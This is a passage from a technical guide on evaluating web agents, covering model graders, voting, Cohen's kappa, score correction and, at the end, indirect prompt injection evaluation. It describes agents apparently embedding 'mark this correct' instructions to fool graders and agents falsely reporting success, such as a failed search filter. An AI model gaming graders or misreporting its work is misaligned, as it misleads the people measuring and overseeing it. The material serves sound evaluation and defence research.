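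A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose the 40 answers came from ordinary runs of an agent that succeeds on one task in seven. About 34 of them would then be wrong, and a grader that rejected everything would agree with a person 85% of the time. Zhou and colleagues don't report how they chose the 40 answers, or whether the one disagreement was a false positive or a false negative. Reporting the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and the share of right answers it rejects is more informative than reporting the rate of agreement.

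Their other, much larger test covered dates and durations. These were the answers in 49 of the 82 tasks, where the grader only had to recognize the same value in another format. They wrote a program that generated 900 pairs of dates and 900 pairs of durations. In the matching pairs, one value appeared in two formats, such as "3rd November 2022" and "2022-11-03". For the other pairs, the program picked a wrong value at random. Both gpt-4-0613 and the later gpt-4-1106-preview judged every pair correctly.

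Random wrong values are easy to reject, though. If the program drew its dates from a single year, a wrong date would fall within a day of the right one only about once in 180 draws. An agent's mistakes are often closer to the right answer. It might read the row above the right one in a list of orders, or report 2 hours 53 minutes instead of 2 hours 58. The pairs also don't test whether the grader can handle a full sentence with several numbers, or a total that it has to add up. A date parser could have judged these pairs without a language model.

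In the remaining 33 tasks, the grader had to judge more than a format. The only evidence on these tasks comes from the 40 hand-checked verdicts. If those verdicts had the same mix as the tasks, about 16 of them concerned something other than dates and durations.

Zhu and colleagues contradict themselves about this validation. In their findings, they criticize WebArena for using a model grader without validating its accuracy or consistency, but their scorecard gives WebArena credit for validating the grader. Zhou and colleagues did validate its accuracy, but they don't report grading the same answer twice, so the criticism is correct only about consistency.

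### A wrong answer that the grader accepted

The generated pairs couldn't have revealed the kind of mistake that Zhu and colleagues found in the task about the walk from MIT to Harvard and the drive to the airport. The agent's two times, 45 and 8 minutes, add up to 53 minutes instead of 63.

To reject this answer, the grader had to identify that it contained no total, add the two times and compare the sum with the reference. It might have skipped the addition and accepted the answer because both parts of the trip had a time. It might have added wrongly, since 53 and 63 differ by one digit. Or it might have judged the two times plausible for Boston and given little weight to the reference. A one-word verdict doesn't show which error occurred.

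The prompt may have contributed. It includes a warning that a right answer can be worded differently, but no warning that a well-worded answer can contain the wrong number. Adding one would be easy, though it wouldn't guarantee that the grader does the sum.

A better fix is to have the model read the answer and write down the total in minutes, then have a program compare that number with 63. The model can still misread the answer, but the extracted number goes into the record, so a person can see the mistake. The task's author could also avoid the problem, and the need for a model, by asking for the total in minutes.

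This is a single example. It shows that the grader can accept a wrong number, but not how often it does.

### Choices in writing the grader

WebArena makes one call per fact. For the task "Compare walking and driving time from AMC Waterfront to Randyland", one call compares the agent's answer with "walking: 2h58min" and another compares it with "driving: 21min". Because each reference has a label, an answer that swaps the two times should fail both calls. Separate calls also show which fact was wrong. A single call for the whole answer is cheaper, but a grader that finds three facts right may overlook a fourth. However, each separate call is another chance to reject a right answer.

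Separate calls also fit poorly with the wording of the prompt. An answer that gives both times contains more than "driving: 21min", so the two aren't strictly equivalent. The grader has to ignore the rest of the answer, and a grader that readily ignores things is easier to fool. The author can avoid this problem by having the agent put each fact in its own field and showing the grader one field at a time.

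Showing the grader the question helps when an answer is short, because "21 minutes" means little on its own. But WebArena's prompt includes the whole intent, which in the chair task also asks the agent to add the chair to a wish list. This could cause a false negative, because a grader might mark an answer that doesn't mention the wish list as only partially correct. A question can also lead a model to work out its own answer instead of comparing the two it was given. For the chair task, it is better to write a separate question for the grader, such as "What delivery time does the product page give?"

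The author also has to decide how the grader should treat extra claims. Suppose an agent answers "3 to 5 business days, or 7 to 10 if it ships from the warehouse". The answer includes the right range, but also a second one that the user might believe. A reasonable instruction is to ignore additions that don't bear on the question and to reject an answer that gives a competing value. The grader can't check whether an addition is true, because it has only the reference.

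A fixed rule can catch some of these cases first. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which extends WebArena to tasks that require looking at images, adds a rule called `must_exclude` that fails any answer containing prohibited text. For the chair, the task's author could prohibit the delivery times of the other chairs. Like other searches for characters, the rule can match too much, so prohibiting "2.00" also rules out "$12.00".

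An agent can also manipulate the grader by including an instruction to mark its answer correct, because the answer becomes part of the grader's prompt. Zhu and colleagues recommend designing model graders to resist this and found that WebArena's grader doesn't. Today's agents may rarely try it on their own, but an agent trained on the grader's verdicts might learn to. An agent might also copy such an instruction from a web page unintentionally. Showing the grader one short field instead of free text makes it harder to include one.

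Finally, the author should name an exact model version and save it with every verdict. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, Koh and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for a check of the same name, and Andreux and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score Surfer 2 on WebArena. Validating one of these models provides little evidence about the others. A company can also withdraw an old version, after which nobody can reproduce the verdicts exactly. Testers who have saved the agents' answers can at least grade them again with the new model and see which verdicts change.

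Put together, a fuzzy check of the delivery time might look like this:

```
question  = "What delivery time does the product page give?"
reference = "3 to 5 business days"

answer = text in the delivery field
if answer is empty or longer than 200 characters:
    fail, and record the reason

verdict = ask GRADER (exact version, temperature 0)
          with question, reference and answer
save the prompt, the reply and the version

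if verdict is not one of the three allowed verdicts:
    record "grader error" and review the run
pass if verdict is exactly "correct"
```

The evaluation function checks for an empty answer before calling the model because WebArena's grader accepted empty replies on infeasible tasks. A temperature of 0 minimizes randomness in a model's output but doesn't make it fully repeatable. Andreux and colleagues report that their graders' verdicts still varied substantially at this setting.

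### Voting among several graders

Andreux and colleagues dealt with this variation by taking the majority verdict of five GPT-4.1 graders, which they describe as independent. If that were true in the statistical sense, the gain would be large. Let $p$ be the chance that one grader is right. The chance that at least three of five are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 0.991, so voting would cut the error rate from 10% to under 1%.

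But the graders are independent only if one grader's mistake on an answer doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. Five calls to the same model are unlikely to meet this condition. If the model tends to skip the addition in the airport task, it will tend to skip it in every call. The table shows how much voting helps when every call misgrades certain answers. In each row, a single grader is right 90% of the time.

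| Source of the single grader's 10% error | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| Chance alone, separately in each call | 99.1% |
| Half from chance, half from answers that fool every call | 94.9% |
| Only answers that fool every call | 90.0% |

Voting can make a wrong verdict on a particular answer more likely. If a single call accepts a wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of five calls accepts it 84% of the time.

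Surfer 2's design could make shared errors more common. The agent includes its own model, which checks each proposed answer and makes the agent keep working if it finds a fault. The wrong answers that reach the five graders have therefore already passed one model's check. If models tend to miss the same faults, these answers will be harder to catch than the average wrong answer.

Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of language-model evaluation at 5–10%, but they don't explain how they measured it or whether it applies to a single grader or to a vote among several. If it applies to a vote, either the individual graders are much less than 90% accurate or their errors are far from independent.

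Voting still helps reduce random variation, and a three-to-two split identifies an answer that a person should check. A unanimous vote is less informative because five copies of one model can make the same mistake. Using models from different developers may reduce these shared mistakes, but measuring the reduction requires a comparison with human verdicts.

### Checking images

Some tasks have no text to compare. In one of VisualWebArena's 910 tasks, the user supplies a picture of a man in a green polo shirt and asks the agent to add something similar to a wish list. Many products would be acceptable, and the shop's text may not include the colour, so it isn't practical to list all their product numbers.

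Koh and colleagues instead use a vision model, BLIP-2-T5XL, which takes an image and a question and replies in text. Their check, `eval_vqa`, opens the wish list, fetches the product photo and sends it to the model with each of two questions: does the photo show a polo shirt, and is the shirt green? The run passes if both replies contain "yes".

The check accepts any green polo shirt, including ones the author never saw. It also accepts a child's size or a shirt with a large logo, since neither question rules them out. Each added question excludes more wrong products but also makes it more likely that the vision model wrongly rejects a correct one. If the shop's data record a property such as size, a state check is more reliable for that property, and the vision model is needed only for properties the data leave out.

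Requiring a reply to *contain* the expected answer is a bit risky for short words. If the expected answer is "no", the reply "not sure" passes. An evaluation function can avoid this by accepting only replies that are exactly "yes" or "no".

In VisualWebArena, the agent and the grader can also share errors. VisualWebArena used BLIP-2-T5XL to write image captions for most of the tested agents that received captions. If the model describes a teal shirt as green, an agent looking for a green shirt may rely on the caption and choose it, and the same model may then confirm the colour when grading. A grader from a different family than any model inside the agent would reduce this risk.

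A different check, `eval_fuzzy_image_match`, involves no language model. It is for tasks such as posting a given picture in a suitable forum. A site may compress or resize an uploaded picture, so comparing the files byte by byte would fail. The check uses the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two images. For patches $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

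where $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1. The run passes if the score is above a threshold that the author sets.

This index measures whether two files show the same picture, so a second photo of the same chair from another angle will score low, and a cropped copy of the original may too. To set the threshold, an author can compress and resize the reference picture the way the site does, score the copies, and then score the most similar other pictures on the site. The threshold should fall between the two groups of scores. If the groups overlap, the index is unsuitable for that task.

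### Whether to keep model graders

WebArena-Verified and Surfer 2 both found WebArena's answer checks inadequate but changed them in opposite ways. WebArena-Verified removed every model grader so that scores wouldn't shift when a prompt changed and the same answer would always get the same score. Surfer 2 replaced the fixed text rules with five model graders to reject wrong answers that happen to contain the required phrase and to accept right answers that differ trivially from the reference.

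With this change, language models also help grade the 221 WebArena tasks that have fixed text rules. Originally, they helped grade only the 82 tasks with fuzzy matching, or 10% of the 812 tasks. If no task is in both groups, the total is now 303, or 37%.

| | Typed values (WebArena-Verified) | Five graders (Surfer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same score | Always | Usually |
| Unforeseen wordings | Accepted only if the code can normalize them | Usually accepted |
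| WebArena's original intents | Need a stated format | Can stay as they are |
| Open-ended answers | Replaced by questions with definite answers | Can stay |
| Repairing a mistake | Correct the code and rescore | Change the prompt or model, then recheck other verdicts |
| Reproducing a score later | Needs the saved answers and the code | Also needs the same model version |

Neither side has published a comparison showing which method makes fewer mistakes. ServiceNow reports about 11% fewer false negatives on the one baseline agent it evaluated, but that figure covers all its repairs, including corrected tasks and clearer instructions, so how much of the reduction came from removing model graders is unknown. Andreux and colleagues don't report how the same runs would have scored under WebArena's original rules. The graders should raise the score on tasks that required an exact match and lower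 it on tasks that required only a phrase, so the overall score could be higher or lower.

This also affects how Surfer 2 compares with other agents. Andreux and colleagues point out that it beat the previous best result even without their corrections to the tasks. But they still used the five graders for that run, while other teams presumably used the original rules, so part of the lead could come from the difference in scoring.

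A direct test would take little work. Testers could score a set of saved answers with both methods, then have a person check every answer on which the methods disagree and a sample of those on which they agree. The sample matters because both methods can make the same mistake, for instance when the reference answer is wrong.

A typed comparison gives repeatable scores, but a bug can make it reject the same right answer every time. Such a bug is easy to reproduce and stays fixed once someone fixes it. With a model grader, changing the prompt to correct one verdict can change others that were right. This is a good reason to prefer typed comparison wherever the answer is a definite value. Such answers include names, prices and counts, as well as the answers to the 49 tasks about dates and durations.

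The case for a model grader is stronger when the task tests the agent's wording. Some VisualWebArena tasks, for example, require the agent to post a comment describing an image, and a description can't be replaced with a typed value.

It is less clear whether infeasible tasks need a language model. VisualWebArena includes 46 of them, and the agent has to explain why each one can't be done. Fuzzy matching compares this explanation with the annotated reason. An agent is less likely to guess a specific reason than one of the five status codes in WebArena-Verified, and an explanation can fit cases that fall between two codes. But the grader must decide whether "I found no such car" means the same as "the only red Toyota costs more than the limit". If the benchmark only measures whether the agent recognized that the task was impossible, the codes are enough.

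The price and delivery time in the chair task are definite values, so a program can check them without a model if the intent specifies a format. If the author prefers to word the intent as a person would, a model can extract the two values and a program can compare them with the correct ones. A benchmark that grades only some tasks with a model should report those scores separately, so that readers can see whether one agent's lead over another depends on them.

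## Grading a whole run with a model when the site's state cannot be read

If the chair task ran on a real shop's website, the tester could not query the shop's database, and any reference answer could go out of date. The tester would still have the trajectory, and someone would have to read it and decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

People can grade whole runs, but it takes a lot of work. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had at least two people grade every run of six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. That came to about 1,800 runs, some with more than 100 screenshots. Fixed checks also become outdated as live sites change. When the team sampled 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. Many live benchmarks therefore have a language model judge the trajectory.

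### What the grader sees

| Input | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | The page as the agent left it | It doesn't show earlier steps, such as a filter or a purchase |
| All screenshots | Evidence for every step | The grader can overlook the important one among a hundred |
| Actions | What the agent clicked and typed | A click doesn't prove that the site accepted it |
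| The agent's reasoning | Why the agent made each choice | It may describe a page incorrectly |
| Final answer | What the user was told | It may contain invented facts |

In the chair task, the final screenshot would show the product page but not the wish list. A grader with only this screenshot would have to rely on the agent's claim that the chair was on the list. Even on a live site, the tester can see whatever the test account's owner can see, so they can open the wish list after the run and save a screenshot of it for the grader.

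Graders that rely on the last page do worse on long runs. Xue and colleagues tested one that is given the final screenshot and the list of actions. Using GPT-4o, it agreed with people on 84.7% of runs by SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, but on only 71.7% of runs by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, which tends to take many more steps. Showing the model every screenshot doesn't solve this. WebVoyager's grader does that, and it also agreed with people less often as Operator's runs got longer, because the model had too much to process.

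The agent's reasoning can mislead a grader more directly. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A grader without the screenshot repeated the agent's claim and passed the run. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the grader accepted that claim too.

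Lù and colleagues also measured how much a picture of the last page helps. They used GPT-4o mini as the grader and always showed it the agent's actions and reasoning. They varied whether it also saw the final screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers), both, or neither:

| Final page shown as | Share of passes that were correct (%) | Share of successful runs passed (%) |
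|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 |
| Neither | 60.7 | 73.9 |

The grader's passes were correct almost as often without any view of the final page as with one, so it must have based most of its verdicts on the agent's account. Its passes were slightly less reliable when it had both views than when it had only the screenshot. GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra input.

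As with answer-only grading, text from the agent can sway a grader that reads it, and here the text on web pages can too.

### How graders compare with experts

The screenshot comparison is a small part of AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues built to test graders. It contains 1,302 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks come from WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, its harder successor WorkArena++, and AssistantBench, the only one that uses the live web. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs as successful or not and noted any side effects or pointless repetition. A second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

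The study compared 12 model graders, along with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of the experts' passes that the grader passed. The table shows the rules and five of the graders:

| Grader | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 |
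| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o with screenshot, in an older design | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 with summaries of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |

No model grader reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed had actually failed. The rule-based checks were more precise, but they rejected 44% of the successful runs. In one of these, the agent gave the correct answer in a full sentence, which failed an exact match.

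On WebArena, these errors changed the order of the agents:

| Agent's model | Experts' success rate (%) | GPT-4o grader (%) | Rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the grader both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. The grader overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 percentage points and GPT-4o by 8. These percentages are consistent with about 78 runs per agent, so the experts' gap is only about seven runs.

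The results also depend on the kind of task. On WorkArena, where a program can read structured business records, the rules had 100% precision and 91.9% recall. The best model grader there overall, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had 94.6% for both. On VisualWebArena, the same grader's precision was only 63.0%. A tester who can read a site's records has little reason to replace a good state check with a model.

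Model graders were especially bad at identifying side effects. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree flagged 91.7% of the runs that had them, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct. For the most precise grader, about 14% were correct. A general question about side effects is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether the agent, for example, also put a second chair in the cart.

The expert labels are open to dispute. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert review 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had passed, and the expert rejected eight. In one of those eight, the agent had to open the product whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one showing a mobile screenshot. If many of the labels are too generous, a strict grader's measured recall is lower than its true recall.

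Earlier research compared graders against an even less reliable standard. In 2024, Jiayi Pan and colleagues reported that their best grader was 80.6% accurate on WebArena, a figure that Lù and colleagues cite. Pan's team measured accuracy against WebArena's own rules, which passed only 53.8% of the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts considered successful, so some of the grader's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same problem on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified, where a grader's precision looked low because the test scripts had rejected valid work.

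### The grader for Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues designed their grader, WebJudge, to use evidence from the whole run without overwhelming the model. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For the chair, these might be the type of chair, the rating, the price and the wish list.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that reach a threshold.
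3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The average agreement with people was higher than for the other graders in the study:

| Grader | With GPT-4o (%) | With o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| Final screenshot and actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebVoyager's grader | 73.9 | 78.7 |

WebJudge calls a model for every screenshot, so Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to select the screenshots. The resulting version, WebJudge-7B, agreed with people on 87.0% of runs and makes only two calls to a large model per run.

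An agreement rate doesn't show how many of a grader's passes are wrong. People passed 84 of 300 runs by the open-source agent Agent-E, and WebJudge with o4-mini passed 81, so WebJudge's estimate of the success rate was off by only one percentage point. But its verdicts differed from the human ones on 41 runs. Given those totals, it must have passed 19 failed runs and rejected 22 successful ones. Nearly a quarter of its passes were wrong, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to study the successful runs or train on them.

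WebJudge's input leaves out the agent's final answer. Some agents don't return one, and Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in these answers often led WebVoyager's grader to pass failed runs. Leaving the answer out prevents this, but it also means that WebJudge can't detect a wrong answer. In the chair task, an agent could open the right page and then tell the user the wrong price. For tasks that ask for information, the grader's input should include the answer and an instruction to look for each claim in the screenshots.

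On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% precision, close to the rules' 83.8%, partly because it was strict. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, while the rules put it at 30.8% and the experts at 55.1%. In this case, replacing the rules with a model hardly reduced the underestimate.

### Kappa, and a test of removing the screenshots

As with WebArena's answer grader, a high agreement rate means little if most runs have the same outcome. Two graders that each failed 90 of 100 runs at random would agree on about 82% of them by chance, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

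$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If the two graders agreed on 90% of the runs, kappa would be $(0.90 - 0.82)/0.18$, or about 0.44.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) reports kappa for an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read the runs, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and labelled each run as a genuine failure, a success that the benchmark had wrongly rejected, a broken task, or unclear. They agreed on 92.7% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 75%, which is high because most runs were genuine failures.

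The audit then removed the screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and Claude Sonnet on 13, and kappa between the two models fell to 0.60. GPT-5.5 identified 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet identified 6 instead of 10, a drop of about 40% for each.

This is better evidence for screenshots than the GPT-4o mini comparison, because the models are stronger and were given screenshots from the whole run. But every run in the audit had been recorded as a failure, so the audit can't show how often screenshots stop a grader from passing a bad run, though the product in the wrong row suggests that they sometimes would.

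Kappa also depends on which runs the graders see. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run where the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause. Kappa was 0.59 between the two groups, but only 0.19 to 0.32 between a group and a model. These runs were harder than average, so the same people and models would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

### A stricter grader from 2026

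Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, built a grader called the Universal Verifier. Like WebJudge, it selects screenshots, but it selects them separately for each requirement.

A model first writes a rubric, a list of requirements with points, from the task alone, because early versions that also saw the run tended to write requirements to fit what the agent had done. Rubrics can also include requirements the user never asked for. One rubric required ticket information and links when the task was only to find a concert on Eventbrite and the artist's songs on Spotify. The model's instructions now forbid this.

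The model then scores every screenshot against every requirement and keeps the most relevant ones for each. In the chair task, a screenshot of the search results might be evidence for "cheapest", while one of the wish list would show that the agent added the chair. The verifier scores the run against the rubric twice, first from the actions alone and then with the screenshots, which helps it catch claims that the screenshots contradict. In one run, the agent reported that a research paper found a 6.2% improvement, but a screenshot of the abstract showed 2.8%. A separate step checks for side effects that the rubric doesn't cover. Grading a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

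The verifier returns both a process score and an outcome. If an agent found the right chair but the live shop demanded a login it didn't have, it could get full marks for process, but the outcome would still be a failure because the user got nothing. The outcome is the relevant measure for success rates. It counts as a success if a reasonable user would consider the task done, so the agent can round $5.95 to $6 but can't make a purchase the user didn't request.

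Rosset and colleagues compared three graders with people on two sets of runs. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. Here a false positive rate is the share of failed runs that a grader passes, and a false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects:

| Grader and set of runs | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) | Kappa |
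|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, internal | 45 | 24 | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's, Browserbase | 60 | 12 | 0.13 |
| WebJudge, internal | 22 | 33 | 0.44 |
| WebJudge, Browserbase | 40 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, internal | 1 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase | 8 | 31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones. Its internal results probably overstate its accuracy, since the developers used the same 140 runs to improve it over 32 rounds of experiments. The Browserbase results are a fairer test, but the published rates imply that only about 17 of those runs succeeded, so the false negative rates are imprecise.

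A better model explains only part of the improvement. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's grader with GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, the grader mostly became stricter. Its false positive rate on the internal set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

On the Browserbase runs, kappa between two people was 0.53 to 0.57, so the verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But kappa between people and the verifier was 0.39 before they saw its reasoning and 0.63 afterwards. They changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, in a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, an annotator had trusted the agent's careful filtering and missed a cheaper car in the results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to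 a confident explanation. To measure a grader's accuracy, a tester should collect people's verdicts before showing them the grader's.

The choice of grader can change a benchmark's results considerably. On WebVoyager, a GPT-5 agent had a success rate of 90.6% under the benchmark's own grader and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. The true rate may lie between the two, because WebVoyager's grader is too lenient and the Universal Verifier is too strict.

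### How the protocol changes the score

Even with a perfect grader, two teams can get different scores on a live benchmark because they run it differently. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, compared how companies and researchers had produced their WebVoyager scores:

| Agent | Tasks used | Who graded | Reported score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner H | Not stated | A model with 5 screenshots | 67 |
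| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2 |
| Convergence's agent | 640 | A model with 15 screenshots, then people checked every run | 82 |
| Operator | Some removed, number not stated | Not stated | 87 |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model, then people corrected its failures | 89 |

The scores aren't comparable because the agents weren't tested on the same tasks. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, made some tasks easier, for example by changing a search for a five-star recipe to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars.

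Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark to remove such choices. Each of their 535 tasks names the website the agent must use, and a script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, so an agent always has to book a hotel the same number of days ahead. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors. The agent gets another try after an outside problem such as a site outage, but not after its own mistakes. Akkil and colleagues also recommend running every test from an American internet address. Annotators, who get written criteria for each task, agreed on 95.9% of verdicts.

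Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. If both annotators passed about 68.6% of the runs, 95.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90, so disagreement over verdicts can't explain the gap. The protocol may not explain all of it either, because the new version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, and the websites and the agent may have changed between the two tests. Separating these effects would require running the same agent on both versions in the same week.

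Akkil and colleagues recommend having people grade live benchmarks until someone has validated an automatic grader more thoroughly. This is reasonable for a score that a company will publish, but rarely practical for the hundreds of runs a team may need each week during development. A team that uses an automatic grader for those runs has to allow for its mistakes.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

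Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate. The grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of successful runs it passes, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of failed runs it rejects. Passes then come from two places: successful runs that the grader recognizes and failed runs that it wrongly accepts. The observed pass rate $q$ is

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Suppose a grader passes 90% of successful runs (sensitivity 0.90) and 15% of failed runs (specificity 0.85). An agent with a true success rate of 40% gets an observed rate of $0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.60$, or 45%, which is close to the true rate. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets an observed rate of $0.09 + 0.135 = 22.5\%$, more than double the true rate, and only 40% of its passes are real. The same grader is much less reliable on hard tasks because it sees more failed runs that it could pass by mistake.

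The formula also shows why Browser Use's method inflates scores. If people recheck only the failures, they restore all the successful runs that the grader rejected but leave the false passes in place. For the 40% agent, the score becomes $0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.60 = 49\%$. This is further from the true rate than the grader's own 45%, because the wrongly rejected runs had partly offset the false passes.

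Solving the equation for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With the same grader, an observed 45% becomes $0.30/0.75$, which is 40% as it should be.

The correction fails completely if $Se + Sp = 1$. The grader then passes successful and failed runs equally often, so the pass rate contains no information about $p$. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the denominator is small and magnifies any random error in $q$. The correction can also fail with a good grader if its sensitivity and specificity come from the wrong runs. Here is what the error rates measured by Rosset and colleagues would do to an observed score of 50%:

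| Grader | Corrected with internal rates (%) | Corrected with Browserbase rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | 16 | −36 |
| WebJudge | 62 | 21 |
| Universal Verifier | 73 | 69 |

A success rate can't be negative, so the Browserbase rates for WebVoyager's grader can't apply to an agent with this score. Both WebJudge results are possible, but they are 41 points apart. Only the Universal Verifier gives similar results with both sets of rates, because its error rates differ little between them.

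A grader's errors can also vary between agents on the same tasks, as when the GPT-4o grader overrated Qwen2.5-VL. Applying the same correction to every agent would then leave the ranking wrong. A tester needs to measure the grader's error rates on each agent separately, by having people grade some of that agent's runs.

Small samples limit how precisely a model grader's accuracy can be measured, as they did for WebArena's answer grader. For *ANCHOR* (2026), a project that generates training data for agents, annotators checked a model grader on 100 runs and agreed with it on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for the agreement rate. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because only the successful runs in the sample count towards it.

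It is often easier to estimate the true rate without using sensitivity and specificity. The tester takes a random sample of the agent's passes and another of its failures, and has people grade both without seeing the model's verdict. If a share $A$ of the passes and a share $B$ of the failures turn out to be successes, then

$$p = qA + (1 - q)B$$

*CUA-Universe* (2026) sampled its grader's verdicts in a similar way. For each of 16 applications, annotators checked 30 runs the grader accepted and 30 it rejected. They found that 475 of the 480 accepted runs had fully succeeded, as had 25 of the 480 rejected ones. After weighting the samples by how often the grader accepted runs, *CUA-Universe* reports 97.0% agreement between grader and annotators and a kappa of 0.94. These runs took place in controlled applications, so a grader on the live web may do much worse.

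For the agent with an observed rate of 45%, $A$ would be 80% and $B$ about 7%, which gives the true rate of 40%. If the model has graded a large number of runs and people check 50 of its passes and 50 of its failures, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If people graded 100 random runs without the model, the margin would be almost 10 points, and they would have to grade about 230 runs to bring it down to 6.

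## Checking whether an attacker's goal was achieved

On many sites, strangers write part of what the agent reads, such as product descriptions, reviews, and forum posts. Any of them can plant instructions to do something the user didn't ask for, and a language model may follow them because it can't reliably tell instructions from ordinary page content. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The adversarial goal is the outcome the attacker wants, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves it.

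An attacked run needs one evaluation function for the user's goal and another for the adversarial goal. The adversarial-goal function lets a tester tell whether a failed run was hijacked or just went wrong. The user-goal function is also needed because an agent that does nothing would otherwise look safe. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a filter that screened for planted instructions cut the attack success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 56.1% to zero. But it also cut the share of attacked runs in which the agent served the customer from 47.4% to under 6%.

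*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports three rates for agents that work with email, banking, travel and Slack tools: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes it under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

### How VWA-Adv builds a case

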